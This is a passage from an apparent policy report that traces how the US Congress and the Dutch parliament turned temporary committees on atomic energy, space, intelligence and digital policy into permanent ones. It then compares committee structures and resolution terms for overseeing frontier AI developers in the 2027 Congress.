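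Johnson filled most of the seats with the chairs and senior minority members of committees with some claim to the subject. Five members and several staff had worked on the earlier inquiry, according to the National Archives. The committee never hired a counsel. Senator Styles Bridges, its senior Republican, suggested saving money by having Gerald Siegel, one of Johnson's lawyers, run the committee.

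Much of this detail comes from NASA's *Legislative Origins of the National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958* (1998), the transcript of a 1992 workshop with people who had worked on the law. Johnson's presidential library co-organised the event, and several speakers had worked for him, so the account is more reliable on procedure than on how much credit Johnson deserves.

The earlier inquiry appears to have saved the Senate some work. When President Eisenhower's bill for a space agency arrived in April, the special committee examined it in six days of hearings with 20 witnesses. The House select committee, which had no earlier inquiry to draw on, took 17 days, heard 48 witnesses, and covered much of the same material. The Senate had also chosen to look mainly at the bill's wording, so the difference overstates how much the earlier inquiry helped. The House passed its version two weeks before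 the Senate did.

Expert staff made a visible difference to the law. Eilene Galloway, a specialist on loan from the Library of Congress, analysed the president's bill and listed its faults. Congress added a White House council on space policy, rules on patents and a clearer division of work with the Defense Department. Willis Shapley, who had worked on the bill at the Bureau of the Budget, thought most of the changes were improvements, but said the agencies could have done nearly all the same things under the original bill.

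On 15 July, the day negotiators from the two chambers settled the final text of the Act, Johnson and Bridges introduced a resolution for a standing committee. Both chambers had created one before Eisenhower signed the Act on 29 July. The House committee had wanted a joint committee modelled on the one for atomic energy, but members removed it on the House floor. Glen Wilson, who worked for Johnson, believed Johnson had telephoned the Speaker to stop the joint committee because he wanted a committee of his own. Johnson then kept the joint committee in the Senate's version so that he could trade it away in the final negotiations.

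Wilson was the clearest link between the temporary and permanent committees. He joined the missile inquiry in November 1957, moved to the special committee in March 1958 and worked for the standing committee until it closed in 1977. The special committee's papers went into the files of the standing committee, whose staff, unlike those of most committees, kept project files open from one Congress to the next. A new employee could therefore follow a spacecraft's history in one place.

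In August 1958 Johnson also won a rule that Congress must authorise NASA's money before appropriating it. The rule applied for one year and became permanent the next, which gave the committees a reason to study the agency every year.

The Senate's standing committee handled only NASA and related non-military work, and the Senate merged its duties into a larger commerce and science committee in February 1977. The House's standing committee also covered the National Science Foundation, technical standards and research in general, according to the National Archives' *Guide to House Records*. It still exists as the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology. Its broader remit probably helped it outlast the excitement about space.

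### Intelligence

In December 1974 the journalist Seymour Hersh reported that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had run illegal operations against thousands of Americans. On 27 January 1975 the Senate voted 82 to 4 to set up an 11-member select committee to find out whether any intelligence or law enforcement agency had done anything "illegal, improper, or unethical", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the vote. Frank Church, an Idaho Democrat, chaired it. The committee had 12 months, later extended to 16, and hired 150 staff, more than seven times as many as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy usually had.

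The Church Committee had to negotiate for secret records. According to the Senate's own history, *Church Committee Created*, Church and his vice-chairman, the Texas Republican John Tower, met President Ford early in 1975 and obtained a promise of cooperation. The final report ran to six volumes and 2,702 pages. Ford wanted the committee to release only a summary, but it published the report anyway on 29 April 1976, according to the Levin Center's *Frank Church and the Church Committee* (2021). The committee had such access because Watergate had just driven Ford's predecessor from office and weakened the presidency, so few later committees could count on the same.

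Three weeks later, on 19 May, the Senate voted 72 to 22 to create a permanent intelligence committee. Kaiser's *Legislative History of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1978) traces similar proposals back to the mid-1950s. In January 1955, Senator Mike Mansfield and 32 co-sponsors proposed a joint intelligence committee modeled on the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, but the proposal failed.

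Five of Church's 11 members joined the new committee: Howard Baker, Barry Goldwater, Gary Hart, Walter Huddleston and Robert Morgan. William Miller, Church's staff director, took the same job there. The new chairman, Daniel Inouye of Hawaii, had not served on Church's committee.

The Senate agreed only after a compromise with the standing committees. The resolution reserved eight of the 15 seats for members of Appropriations, Armed Services, Foreign Relations and Judiciary, and the new committee had to share jurisdiction over the Pentagon's intelligence agencies and the FBI with the committees that already oversaw them. Senators also consulted the CIA about the draft. In December 1975 Senator Charles Percy's office asked the CIA's director for a series of "off the record" meetings on how Congress should oversee intelligence, according to The Cipher Brief, a website on security affairs. Legislators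 need an agency's knowledge of its own work, but the agency also benefits from weak oversight.

Otis Pike of New York led the House's own temporary inquiry in 1975. It ended in a dispute over secret information, and the House voted to block publication of the inquiry's report. The House did not create a permanent committee until July 1977, 14 months after the Senate.

### Digital policy in the Netherlands

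Unlike the American committees, the Dutch one studied parliament itself. On 3 July 2019 the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, asked seven members from seven parties to study how it could learn more about digital technology and gain more control over the technology's effects. Kathalijne Buitenweg of the green party GroenLinks chaired the committee, which examined how other parliaments handled the subject and how the Tweede Kamer had debated it. Its report, *Update vereist* ("Update required"), appeared on 28 May 2020 and recommended a standing committee on digital affairs.

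Members debated the report on 30 September, and every party group except the right-wing PVV then voted for the standing committee, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Stemming motie Meer parlementaire grip op digitalisering*. The house set up the standing committee after the March 2021 election. The temporary committee may have mattered less than this sequence suggests, because the trade magazine Computable (2020) reported that people had expected its recommendation before it started work.

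Few members carried over to the standing committee. At least four of the seven, including Buitenweg and the vice-chair, Kees Verhoeven, left parliament at the 2021 election. One member who stayed, Danai van Weerdenburg, belonged to a party that had opposed the standing committee. She was one of four members at a 2023 debate on digital government, whose agenda included failures of DigiD, the login system for public services (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Turnout at such debates is normally small because each party sends one spokesperson or nobody.

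The standing committee takes the lead on bills and government letters about digital policy, while other committees follow the items that concern them. Eight other committees had marked items on the agenda for one meeting in July 2025, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Besluitenlijst van de procedurevergadering van woensdag 2 juli 2025* (2025). Sharing the work takes time, but it lets members who know about defence or schools see the digital files that affect those areas.

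Nobody appears to have published a formal evaluation of the committee. The nearest thing is a June 2025 report by two of its members, who had studied how the state applies the law through software. In *Digitale rechtsstaat*, Kathmann and Six Dijkstra (2025) concluded that the house still saw too little of how digital systems carried out its laws, because nobody showed members how officials had translated a law into software. They proposed a "digital test", a set of questions to help members find out. After four years, the committee had learned enough to identify a specific gap and suggest a remedy, but had not closed it.

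### What it took to become permanent

The temporary committees that could report bills got permanent successors fastest. The atomic energy committee wrote its successor into its own bill, and Congress created standing successors to the space committees alongside those committees' legislation. The Church Committee and the Dutch committee could only make recommendations, and their successors took 16 months and about two years, respectively. Urgency explains part of the difference, since Congress was reacting to a new weapon in 1945 and a Soviet lead in 1958.

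Recurring work also gave members a reason to keep learning. The Atomic Energy Commission and NASA were new agencies that would need laws, money and senior appointments for years, so somebody in Congress had to handle them. The intelligence agencies already existed and had budgets, and the Dutch committee had a steady flow of government bills and European rules to deal with.

The established committees also had to accept the new one. Senate leaders won them over by giving their members seats, first on the special committee on space and later on the intelligence committee. This also brought in people who knew defence or foreign policy. Support from congressional leaders was useful but not essential. The majority leaders of the two chambers chaired the temporary committees on space, but McMahon had been a senator for less than a year when he became chair of his committee.

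A committee's legal form affects what it can demand. Congress created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy by law, while the other four permanent committees rest on resolutions or decisions of a single chamber. The Congressional Research Service points out that an agency might have ignored a duty to inform the Joint Committee if the duty had appeared only in a resolution. But a committee created by law is also harder to remove. The House stripped the Joint Committee of its power over bills in January 1977, but ending the committee took another law, which the president signed on 20 September that year.

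### When the overseer promotes the industry

In a 1976 report, the campaign group Common Cause called the Joint Committee the "huckster for the nuclear power industry" and argued for its abolition, according to *Industry wins nuclear battles, but war goes on*. By then Congress had split up the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the agency both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety.

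There is good evidence that the committee promoted the programmes it oversaw. From 1949 it urged a cautious Commission to expand them, and from 1955 it tried to speed up civilian nuclear power. It rejected budget ceilings that ruled out projects it favoured. In 1957 Congress decided that the government would cover up to $500 million of the damage from a reactor accident. The committee's executive director had proposed that figure as a midpoint between the unlimited cover that industry wanted and what more cautious people in Congress would accept.

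The usual meaning of capture, in which an industry wins over its overseer, does not quite fit the committee, which was enthusiastic about atomic energy before there was a civilian nuclear industry to lobby it. It often pushed the agency further than the agency wanted to go. Green and Rosenthal thought a "positive sense of mission" was the essence of the committee, and judged that under ordinary committees the country would almost certainly have spent less on atomic energy and had less advanced technology. Members who supported the mission stayed for decades, which kept out newcomers who might have asked about safety and waste.

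Secrecy made it hard for the rest of Congress to question this consensus. Stuart Symington had served on the Senate Armed Services Committee for 18 years when he joined the Joint Committee in 1971, but until then he had not known how many atomic weapons the US military had or where it kept them. Most members of Congress lacked both the information and the interest to challenge the committee, so they almost always followed it when it was united. Congress had its specialists, as the informational theory recommends, but it usually received one finished bill and had nothing to compare it with.

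The space committees also had ties to their agency, though milder ones. Johnson wanted the annual authorisation rule because it would protect NASA from cuts by the appropriations committees, and Wilson thought that the agency received much more money as a result. Spencer Beresford, who had been a lawyer for the House select committee and then its standing successor, became NASA's general counsel in 1963. Officials had courted members even earlier. In 1958 people from the aeronautics agency that hoped to become NASA met Senator Bridges in a hotel suite because he did not want the Pentagon to know. Yet the Senate space committee could also investigate the agency it supported, as it did in hearings on the fire that killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967.

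The Senate tried to prevent this problem on its intelligence committee by limiting members to eight years. Members could learn a great deal in that time, but the committee regularly lost the people who knew most. The 9/11 Commission later recommended dropping such limits so that members could build expertise, and the Senate dropped its limit in October 2004.

The atomic committee was permanent, secretive and united, and for most of its life it had sole charge of its subject, so it is impossible to say which of these features did the most damage. The intelligence and Dutch committees share their subjects with other committees, and neither has a comparable reputation for promoting what it oversees. Critics of intelligence oversight have more often called it weak.

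### What the choice of cases hides

This section includes only temporary committees that became permanent, so it cannot show how often a temporary committee leads to a permanent one. It leaves out temporary committees that ended with no successor, such as the House committee on global warming and the European Parliament's committee on AI, and permanent committees that a chamber set up directly, as the House of Commons did in 1979.

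These cases may also make the temporary stage look more important than it was. Each subject was already important enough to hold a legislature's attention, and Congress might have created a permanent committee on space anyway. Guyford Stever, an engineer who advised on the new agency, told the 1992 workshop that advancing technology had made the pressure for action inevitable, though he agreed that Johnson had sped up the law.

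Two failed proposals help separate the effect of a temporary committee from the importance of its subject. Vandenberg's proposal for a joint committee on atomic energy died in the House in 1945, but Congress accepted a stronger one ten months later, after the special committee's work. Mansfield's proposal for an intelligence committee failed in the 1950s, but the Senate accepted a similar idea in 1976, after the Church Committee had exposed the agencies' conduct. In both cases the temporary committee produced evidence and a draft that the earlier proposal had lacked. But other things had changed too, especially between 1955 and 1976, when Vietnam and Watergate made senators far less willing to trust the executive.

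### How AI differs

| Subject | Who held the key information | Who did most of the work | Typical pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic energy | One government agency, behind secrecy laws | The state, joined by power companies after 1954 | Eleven years from the 1946 Act to the first large US nuclear power station |
| Space | NASA and the armed forces | The state, through contractors | Projects that ran for years, with annual budgets |
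| Intelligence | The agencies | The state | Secret operations of any length, run by long-lived agencies |
| Dutch digital policy | Ministries and their suppliers | The state and companies | New systems and European rules every year |
| Frontier AI | The developers | Companies | New models several times a year |

AI developers do not rely on Congress for money, unlike the agencies that the American committees oversaw. Congress could pass a law requiring companies to keep a committee informed, but the committee would have to enforce it with subpoenas and the threat of legislation. The committee could not block a chief executive's appointment, whereas the Joint Committee could have blocked McCone's.

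The reasons for secrecy also differ. Much of the information about atomic weapons was secret by law, so legislators could obtain it by changing the law, as they did in 1946 and 1954. AI companies keep test results private to protect their business, and some results may also be dangerous to publish. A committee could promise confidentiality, but the Joint Committee's record shows that a small group with exclusive access can end up withholding information from colleagues.

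Atomic energy most resembled AI after 1954, when private companies began to build and run reactors. The enthusiasm of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy then became hard to defend, because its members were both promoting the industry and judging its safety. Legislators who see AI as a race with China could end up in the same position, much as concern about the Soviet Union encouraged the Joint Committee to press for more atomic development.

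Long service was more valuable in the older fields because they changed more slowly. What Wilson learned about a spacecraft stayed useful for years because NASA took years to build it. A specialist's knowledge of AI test results goes out of date much faster.

The Dutch committee is closest to AI in subject and date. It has begun to work on AI itself, agreeing in January 2025 to hold a round table on the technology's opportunities. But it mostly oversees Dutch ministers, who have to answer its questions. Even so, its members had difficulty seeing how their own government's software applied the law, and a model that a company in California is testing before release would be much harder for them to examine.

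## Which committee structures suit oversight of frontier AI developers

Most plans for overseeing AI companies in the next US Congress start by creating a new committee, as Congress did for atomic energy and intelligence. Democrats will control both chambers from 3 January 2027, but by early December they had not agreed on whether they needed a new committee or what kind it should be.

### The proposals for the new Congress

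In September 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Senate leaders John Thune and Chuck Schumer to support a select committee that would start with the new Congress. His office said the committee would have members and leaders from both parties, subpoena power and a duty to recommend legislation. Since it would not report bills itself, standing committees would still handle them.

Senator Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico also called for a bipartisan select committee. He thinks Congress needs a dedicated panel to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). Coordinating differs from investigating because it requires persuading committee chairs to share evidence and agree on who handles which bill, and a subpoena doesn't help with that.

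Senator John Hickenlooper sent his letter of 19 November to the two candidates for majority leader, Schumer and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland. In the text his office released, he suggested a select committee with the "power and resources" to help the Senate keep pace with AI, but he did not name the powers or give an end date. He also wrote that its work would help position Democrats as the party Americans trust. This fits poorly with Gallego's plan, because Republicans have little reason to join a committee meant to improve the Democrats' reputation. A day later, Senate Democrats were still debating how to set limits on AI quickly, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026).

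Van Hollen replied to Hickenlooper with a newer plan, reported on 23 November in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader battle* (Giella, 2026). He wants a bipartisan joint committee to develop legislation, stronger oversight by the existing committees, and a revived Office of Technology Assessment, the advisory office that Congress stopped funding in 1995. Usually a select committee investigates and standing committees write the bills, but Van Hollen would reverse this. An advantage of his plan is that the ongoing work of overseeing companies would stay with permanent committees. A spokesperson for Schumer replied that the leader had been working for months with incoming committee chairs on an AI agenda for January, which needs no new committee. Giella cited a count of 16 senators backing Schumer, six backing Van Hollen and about 31 undeclared.

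Bill Foster of Illinois and Ted Lieu of California are leading the push for a House select committee. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, cites a Politico report that the committee would have subpoena power and that Hakeem Jeffries was open to creating it. Jeffries has since become the Democrats' choice for Speaker.

The Center for American Progress proposes a joint select committee on a narrower subject, automated AI research. A narrow committee could start with a specific bill, which would give its members more reason to learn. Van Hollen already wants to prohibit AI self-improvement that could escape human control, and Hickenlooper suggested considering a ban.

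| Proposal | Form | Main purpose or power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallego | Senate select committee | Subpoenas, hearings, recommendations for legislation | Request to Senate leaders |
| Luján | Senate select committee | Coordinating AI policy | Public call |
| Hickenlooper | Senate select committee | Constant attention to AI, alongside existing committees | Request to the candidates for majority leader |
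| Van Hollen | Joint committee | Developing bipartisan legislation | Part of his campaign for majority leader |
| Foster and Lieu | House select committee | Subpoena power | Jeffries reportedly open to it |
| Center for American Progress | Joint select committee | Action on automated AI research | Think tank's proposal |

The House plan is the easiest to carry out, because a simple majority can adopt it on the first day. A House select committee would expire with the Congress on 3 January 2029 unless the next House renewed it. In the Senate, the founding resolution would have to set the end date, and opponents can keep debate going until 60 senators vote to end it. Hickenlooper wrote that Democrats could hold as many as 56 seats, so they would need at least four Republicans to end debate. A new standing committee would be harder to create, because it requires changing the Senate's rules,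 and ending debate on a rule change takes two-thirds of the senators voting. Both chambers would have to approve a joint committee. These voting rules favour select committees, whether or not such committees are better at oversight.

### The argument for a select committee

The case for a select committee can be set out in five premises.

1. Congress needs to oversee frontier AI developers more closely, and soon.
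2. The existing committees have not done so.
3. They fell short because of how Congress divides its work, so a change of majority will not fix the problem.
4. A select committee would fix it.
5. The benefits would outweigh the time and goodwill it costs to set up.

Members of both parties support closer oversight. In September, Missouri Republican Josh Hawley called OpenAI's conduct in the Hugging Face attack "reckless", and Republican leader Thune was negotiating an AI safety bill with Democrat Amy Klobuchar and Republican Ted Cruz.

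The existing committees have a better record on legislation than on investigation. In August 2026 The Next Web, a technology news site, listed politicians' efforts to press AI companies. These included a committee's request for a briefing, two Senate letters and three House letters, but no hearings or subpoenas. Yet in June the House science committee had passed ten AI bills in one day, according to *Ranking Member Lofgren Applauds Passage of Ten AI Bills* (2026), from Representative Lofgren's office.

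The argument depends most on why the committees investigated so little. Republicans ran both chambers in 2025 and 2026, and the minority could request hearings but not call them. In June 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Senate Banking, had to write to its chairman to ask for a hearing with Trump administration officials, including the Treasury and Commerce secretaries (Senate Banking Committee, *Warren Presses Banking Chairman Scott to Hold Additional AI Hearing*, 2026). According to Hendrix and Jackson, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came off the witness list for a hearing on Nvidia that the committee was preparing for 3 December. From January a Democratic chair can call Lutnick without a new committee. Foster told Politico that Democrats must not repeat the "Republicans' mistake" of letting Congress stay uninvolved, which blames the party in charge more than the committee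 system.

The years 2023 and 2024, when Democrats ran the Senate, give some support to the structural explanation. At the first closed forum on AI, Schumer asked whether government should have a role in oversight, and he said everyone in the room raised a hand, according to Fortune (2024). The four senators behind the forums, known as the Senate AI Working Group, then passed their recommendations to the standing committees. The group asked those committees to consider AI together with other emerging technologies and encouraged the executive branch to keep Congress informed, but it could not compel either. The Rules Committee voted on AI legislation the day the recommendations came out, but Congress passed no general AI law that year. Republicans controlled the House, however, so neither period separates the effect of committee structure from the effect of party control. The coming Congress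 will be a better test. If Democrats chair the committees in both chambers and still investigate little, committee structure is probably the reason.

A select committee's main promise is focus, and standing committees do shift their attention with the news. Hendrix and Jackson list the technology investigations that members say they will pursue, with AI companies and policy as one of ten categories. All four entries for 23 November concern Nvidia, whose chief executive had just returned to the job. A select committee's attention would also follow the news, though its founding resolution could restrict it to companies that develop advanced models.

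Focusing only on AI may not be enough to make committee members learn about it. Democrats plan to introduce many bills on AI systems and data centres, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Under the informational theory, the committees that receive those bills have the most decisions to make and so the most reason to learn. A select committee that works only on AI but receives none of the bills may know less than Energy and Commerce.

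### Objections from the existing committees

LaCasse reports that winning over Democrats on committees that already oversee AI could be difficult. Some of their likely objections are meant to protect their committees' jurisdiction, but others have merit.

Members of the House science committee can argue that they already know the subject and have advanced legislation on it. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June they advanced a bill to put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, into law. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, led the House's 2024 AI task force and chairs the committee's research subcommittee. Supporters of a select committee can reply that a law about a testing office leaves the companies unexamined. The House Science Committee's *Research and Technology Subcommittee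 Hearing* (2026) shows that on 1 December Obernolte's subcommittee held a hearing on how AI is "improving American lives and advancing discovery". The benefits of AI are a proper subject for a research subcommittee, and this was a single hearing. But a chair who knows AI well, whether of a standing or a select committee, can still choose not to press companies on its dangers.

Members can also object that a select committee would duplicate their work. A company might have to answer questions from several committees about the same events, and could give each a partial account. Joint interviews are a practical way to address this. The House's permanent select committee on intelligence, standing committee on foreign affairs and temporary select committee on China arranged to interview Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, together on 1 December, so all three would hear the same answers. The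 arrangement depended on the chairs wanting to cooperate, and the chairs of competing AI committees may not.

Delay is a more serious objection to a select committee. A standing committee has staff, rules and subpoena power when a new Congress begins on 3 January, while a select committee needs a resolution, a budget, members and a staff director. The House did not approve its committee on global warming until March 2007, two months into that Congress. The standing committees could cover the gap by requesting documents in January and sharing them with the select committee later. Their chairs would have to agree to this before they knew who would lead the new committee, and they might reasonably ask for seats on it in return.

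Supporters of a select committee therefore have a weaker case than they suggest if they rely on what Congress failed to do in 2025 and 2026. Their stronger argument is that standing committees tend to put off investigative work when they have bills to finish, as they probably will in 2027.

### Five structures compared

The ratings below are judgements. They combine the formal models, the measured evidence on members and staff, and the record of earlier committees.

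| Structure | Learning speed | Retention | Agenda control | Independence from industry | Tasks it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary select committee | Fast if it hires people who know the field | Poor | Investigates, seldom handles bills | Good if leaders choose members without ties, poor if it lacks staff | Requesting documents and questioning executives after an incident |
| Permanent select committee | Slow to create, then steady | Good | Depends on its resolution | Good at first, but members may grow close to companies | Comparing successive safety reports, checking promises |
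| Joint committee | Slow, because both chambers must agree | Depends on whether it is permanent | Seldom handles bills, but can draft for both chambers | Mixed: a larger shared staff, but a single target for lobbyists | Judging a proposed rule |
| Subcommittee of a standing committee | Starts at once, but divides its time | Good if staff stay | Strong, through the full committee | Mixed: attracts lobbyists, but can threaten legislation | Judging a proposed rule, checking promises |
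| Temporary committee with a planned handover | Fast if it hires people who know the field | Fair to good if people move as well as files | Investigates, then its successor handles bills | As for a temporary committee, and companies gain less by waiting | Document requests and questioning first, then rules and promises |

To notice what nobody has tested, a committee of any structure needs specialists who have tested AI models. Any of these committees can hire such specialists or call government testers as witnesses.

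The subcommittee looks strongest on paper because it is permanent and has a route to a vote, but an inquiry can still end when the majority changes. In September Hawley told OpenAI that his disaster management subcommittee, part of the Senate homeland security committee, planned to investigate the company's role in the Hugging Face attack, and he asked for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. The inquiry shows how freely a chair can interpret a subcommittee's subject. A Democrat will take over in January and can drop the inquiry or continue it. The staff who know which questions OpenAI answered well may leave with the old majority. A subcommittee created for AI alone would have a clearer duty to continue, though its members would still divide their time among the full committee's other subjects.

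A permanent select committee suits the work of comparing successive safety reports, which requires years of familiarity but little legislative power. However, a permanent committee can grow too close to the industry it oversees, as the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did. Term limits could reduce that risk, but the Senate intelligence committee's former limits show that they also drain expertise. Congress would also have to create a permanent committee before it knew which companies and technologies would matter in five years.

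Joint committees are slower to create and, except for the one on atomic energy, have rarely handled bills. They prevent a company from telling the House one thing and the Senate another. Van Hollen's plan to have a joint committee draft legislation makes sense for AI, because a single text agreed by members of both chambers could save months of negotiation. The 2011 deficit committee was also asked to draft legislation and was guaranteed a vote on it, but its members could not agree.

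A planned handover addresses the main weakness of a temporary committee. When the chamber creates the committee, it also names the permanent body that will take over the work and reserves places there for some of the members and staff. The promise of a place also gives members a reason to learn. In the earlier illustration, each yearly decision was worth 0.0525 to a committee that had learned its subject. Without a handover, lasting knowledge is therefore worth 0.105 to a two-year committee that makes one decision a year. Its members will not learn the subject if the effort amounts to 0.15 on the same scale.

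Now suppose that members have a chance q of a seat on a successor that makes four more decisions. The value of learning becomes

0.105 + 0.21q

which passes 0.15 when q reaches about 0.21. **A chance of slightly more than one in five is enough.** The effect is much weaker when knowledge loses half its value each year, because little of it remains by the third year. In that case even a certain seat raises the value only from 0.079 to 0.103. A handover therefore does most for knowledge that lasts, such as how companies run their tests and which executives give straight answers.

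The plan's weakness is that a later majority can abandon it, because the next House will adopt its own rules in January 2029. The handover would be safer if it happened before then, while the people who promised it are still in charge.

### Terms to write into the founding resolution

The wording of the resolution may matter more than the committee's name. Some of the terms below have reasonably good evidence behind them, while others are guesses about what would work.

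| Term | Workable setting | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Length of life | Two years, with the handover decided by month 18 | One court case, the formal model, judgement |
| Staff | About 20, several of whom have tested AI models | Good evidence that staff matter, judgement on the number |
| Subpoenas | Chair and vice-chair together, or a committee vote if they disagree | Judgement |
| Shared members | At least half from committees that handle AI bills | Several cases, no measured comparison |
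| Secret material | Cleared staff and written rules for company secrets | Judgement |
| Records | A named successor and an indexed list of companies' promises | Several cases, judgement |
| Technical office | Permanent, serving every committee | The best evidence of any term, though from two committees |

A committee needs enough time to win a dispute over documents. In October 2015 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, who ran the classified advertising website Backpage, in an inquiry into sex trafficking. Ferrer refused to comply, and in March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court. In August, ten months after the subpoena, a judge ordered him to produce the documents.

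If a House select committee sent a subpoena in April 2027 and the dispute lasted about ten months, as the Senate's did, the committee would win in February 2028, with almost a year left to use what it received. If it waited until January 2028, it would win in November, with less than two months left. A committee with a one-year life would probably run out of time. The House might also need longer than the Senate, which relied on a law that lets it ask a court to enforce subpoenas against private parties. The House has no equivalent law. One case cannot establish how long such disputes usually last, but it shows that a company with good lawyers can delay compliance for most of a year.

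The evidence on staff is stronger. Committees that lost their technology advisers in 1995 heard from fewer researchers, and members who lost staff that year became less effective lawmakers. The right number of staff is harder to know, but the atomic energy committee's average of about 20 is a reasonable guide. If each person cost $250,000 a year with benefits, 20 staff would cost $10 million over two years. The global warming committee's total budget for its first two years was $3.7 million, not adjusted for inflation.

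Pay is the larger obstacle. Congress caps staff salaries in the low $200,000s, far below what AI companies offer experienced researchers. Some people would accept lower pay. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Gallego's letter, is one of several researchers who have left developers over safety. Companies would question the impartiality of these researchers, so a committee should also hire people from universities and government testing teams. It could ask staff not to join a frontier AI developer for a year after they leave. That would protect the committee's confidential evidence but also put off some good candidates, though nobody has measured how many.

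Gallego wants shared leadership and subpoena power, which can conflict. A committee with six members from each party needs a vote from the other side to issue a contested subpoena, so either party can protect a company it favours. With a seven-to-five split, the majority can act alone, but the minority may treat the inquiry as a partisan exercise. A reasonable compromise is to let the chair and vice-chair issue subpoenas together and send disagreements to a committee in which the majority has one extra seat, as on the Church Committee, which had six Democrats and five Republicans. The resolution could also set a short deadline for replies and require companies to list every document they withhold and why. These rules would save time, but there is no good evidence on which of them produces the best investigations.

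The records of the global warming committee, the European Parliament's AI committee and the Senate intelligence committee all support sharing members with standing committees. None of these cases has a comparison group, so shared seats may have gone to the most interested members. Shared members are also busy, and some will protect their home committee's jurisdiction. Congress can ease the workload by exempting the committee from limits on committee assignments, as the House did in 2007.

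Access to secret material matters more now than in 2023, when the Senate held its forums on AI, because part of the government's work with AI companies now happens out of public view. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release, and by September it had shared details with a few companies but not with the public. Advocates asked for the terms, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them. In August five Democratic senators asked the administration to explain how it limits access to advanced models, "with a classified annex if necessary", according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. One of them was Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate intelligence committee, according to his office's *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

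Warner's committee already has cleared staff and secure rooms. A new committee would need to share some of the intelligence committee's staff or hire people who already hold clearances, because new clearances can take months. Clearances and the penalties for leaking government secrets do not cover company secrets such as a developer's training methods, and the Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in the chamber. Companies will be more willing to hand over sensitive test results if the committee adopts written rules on who may read them and sends outside advisers only what they need. The rules should also list the kinds of findings the committee will publish anyway, or companies will use confidentiality to keep embarrassing results from the public.

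When a House committee closes, its unpublished records normally go to the National Archives, and most stay closed to the public for 30 years. A later committee can ask for them, but it has to know what to ask for. After the January 6 committee ended, its former chair and the Republican who inherited its files disagreed about whether it had preserved everything it should have. A resolution can prevent some of these problems by naming the committee that will receive the records, as the House did for its global warming committee. The most useful file for a successor would be a dated list of what each company promised, with the transcript page and the evidence received so far. Companies that supplied confidential documents would also need to know that the successor must follow the same rules. The space committees' project files show that an orderly archive helps new staff, but nobody has measured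 how much a successor gains from one.

A permanent technical office would make the choice of committee less important, because it would keep its knowledge when a committee closed. It would also make learning easier for every committee, including those that handle AI only occasionally. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding Congress's technical staff, and Van Hollen wants the revived office to be independent of the executive branch. Independence matters because staff at the federal centre for testing AI answer to the Commerce Secretary, and still would under Obernolte's bill.

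Congress never repealed the 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so it could revive the office by funding it. The office had a board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, but Congress still defunded it in 1995. Many of its studies took more than a year, long enough for an AI company to release several new models. A revived office would need to brief members within days of a major release or incident and reserve long studies for questions that change more slowly, such as how to define the version of a model that outside testers must receive.
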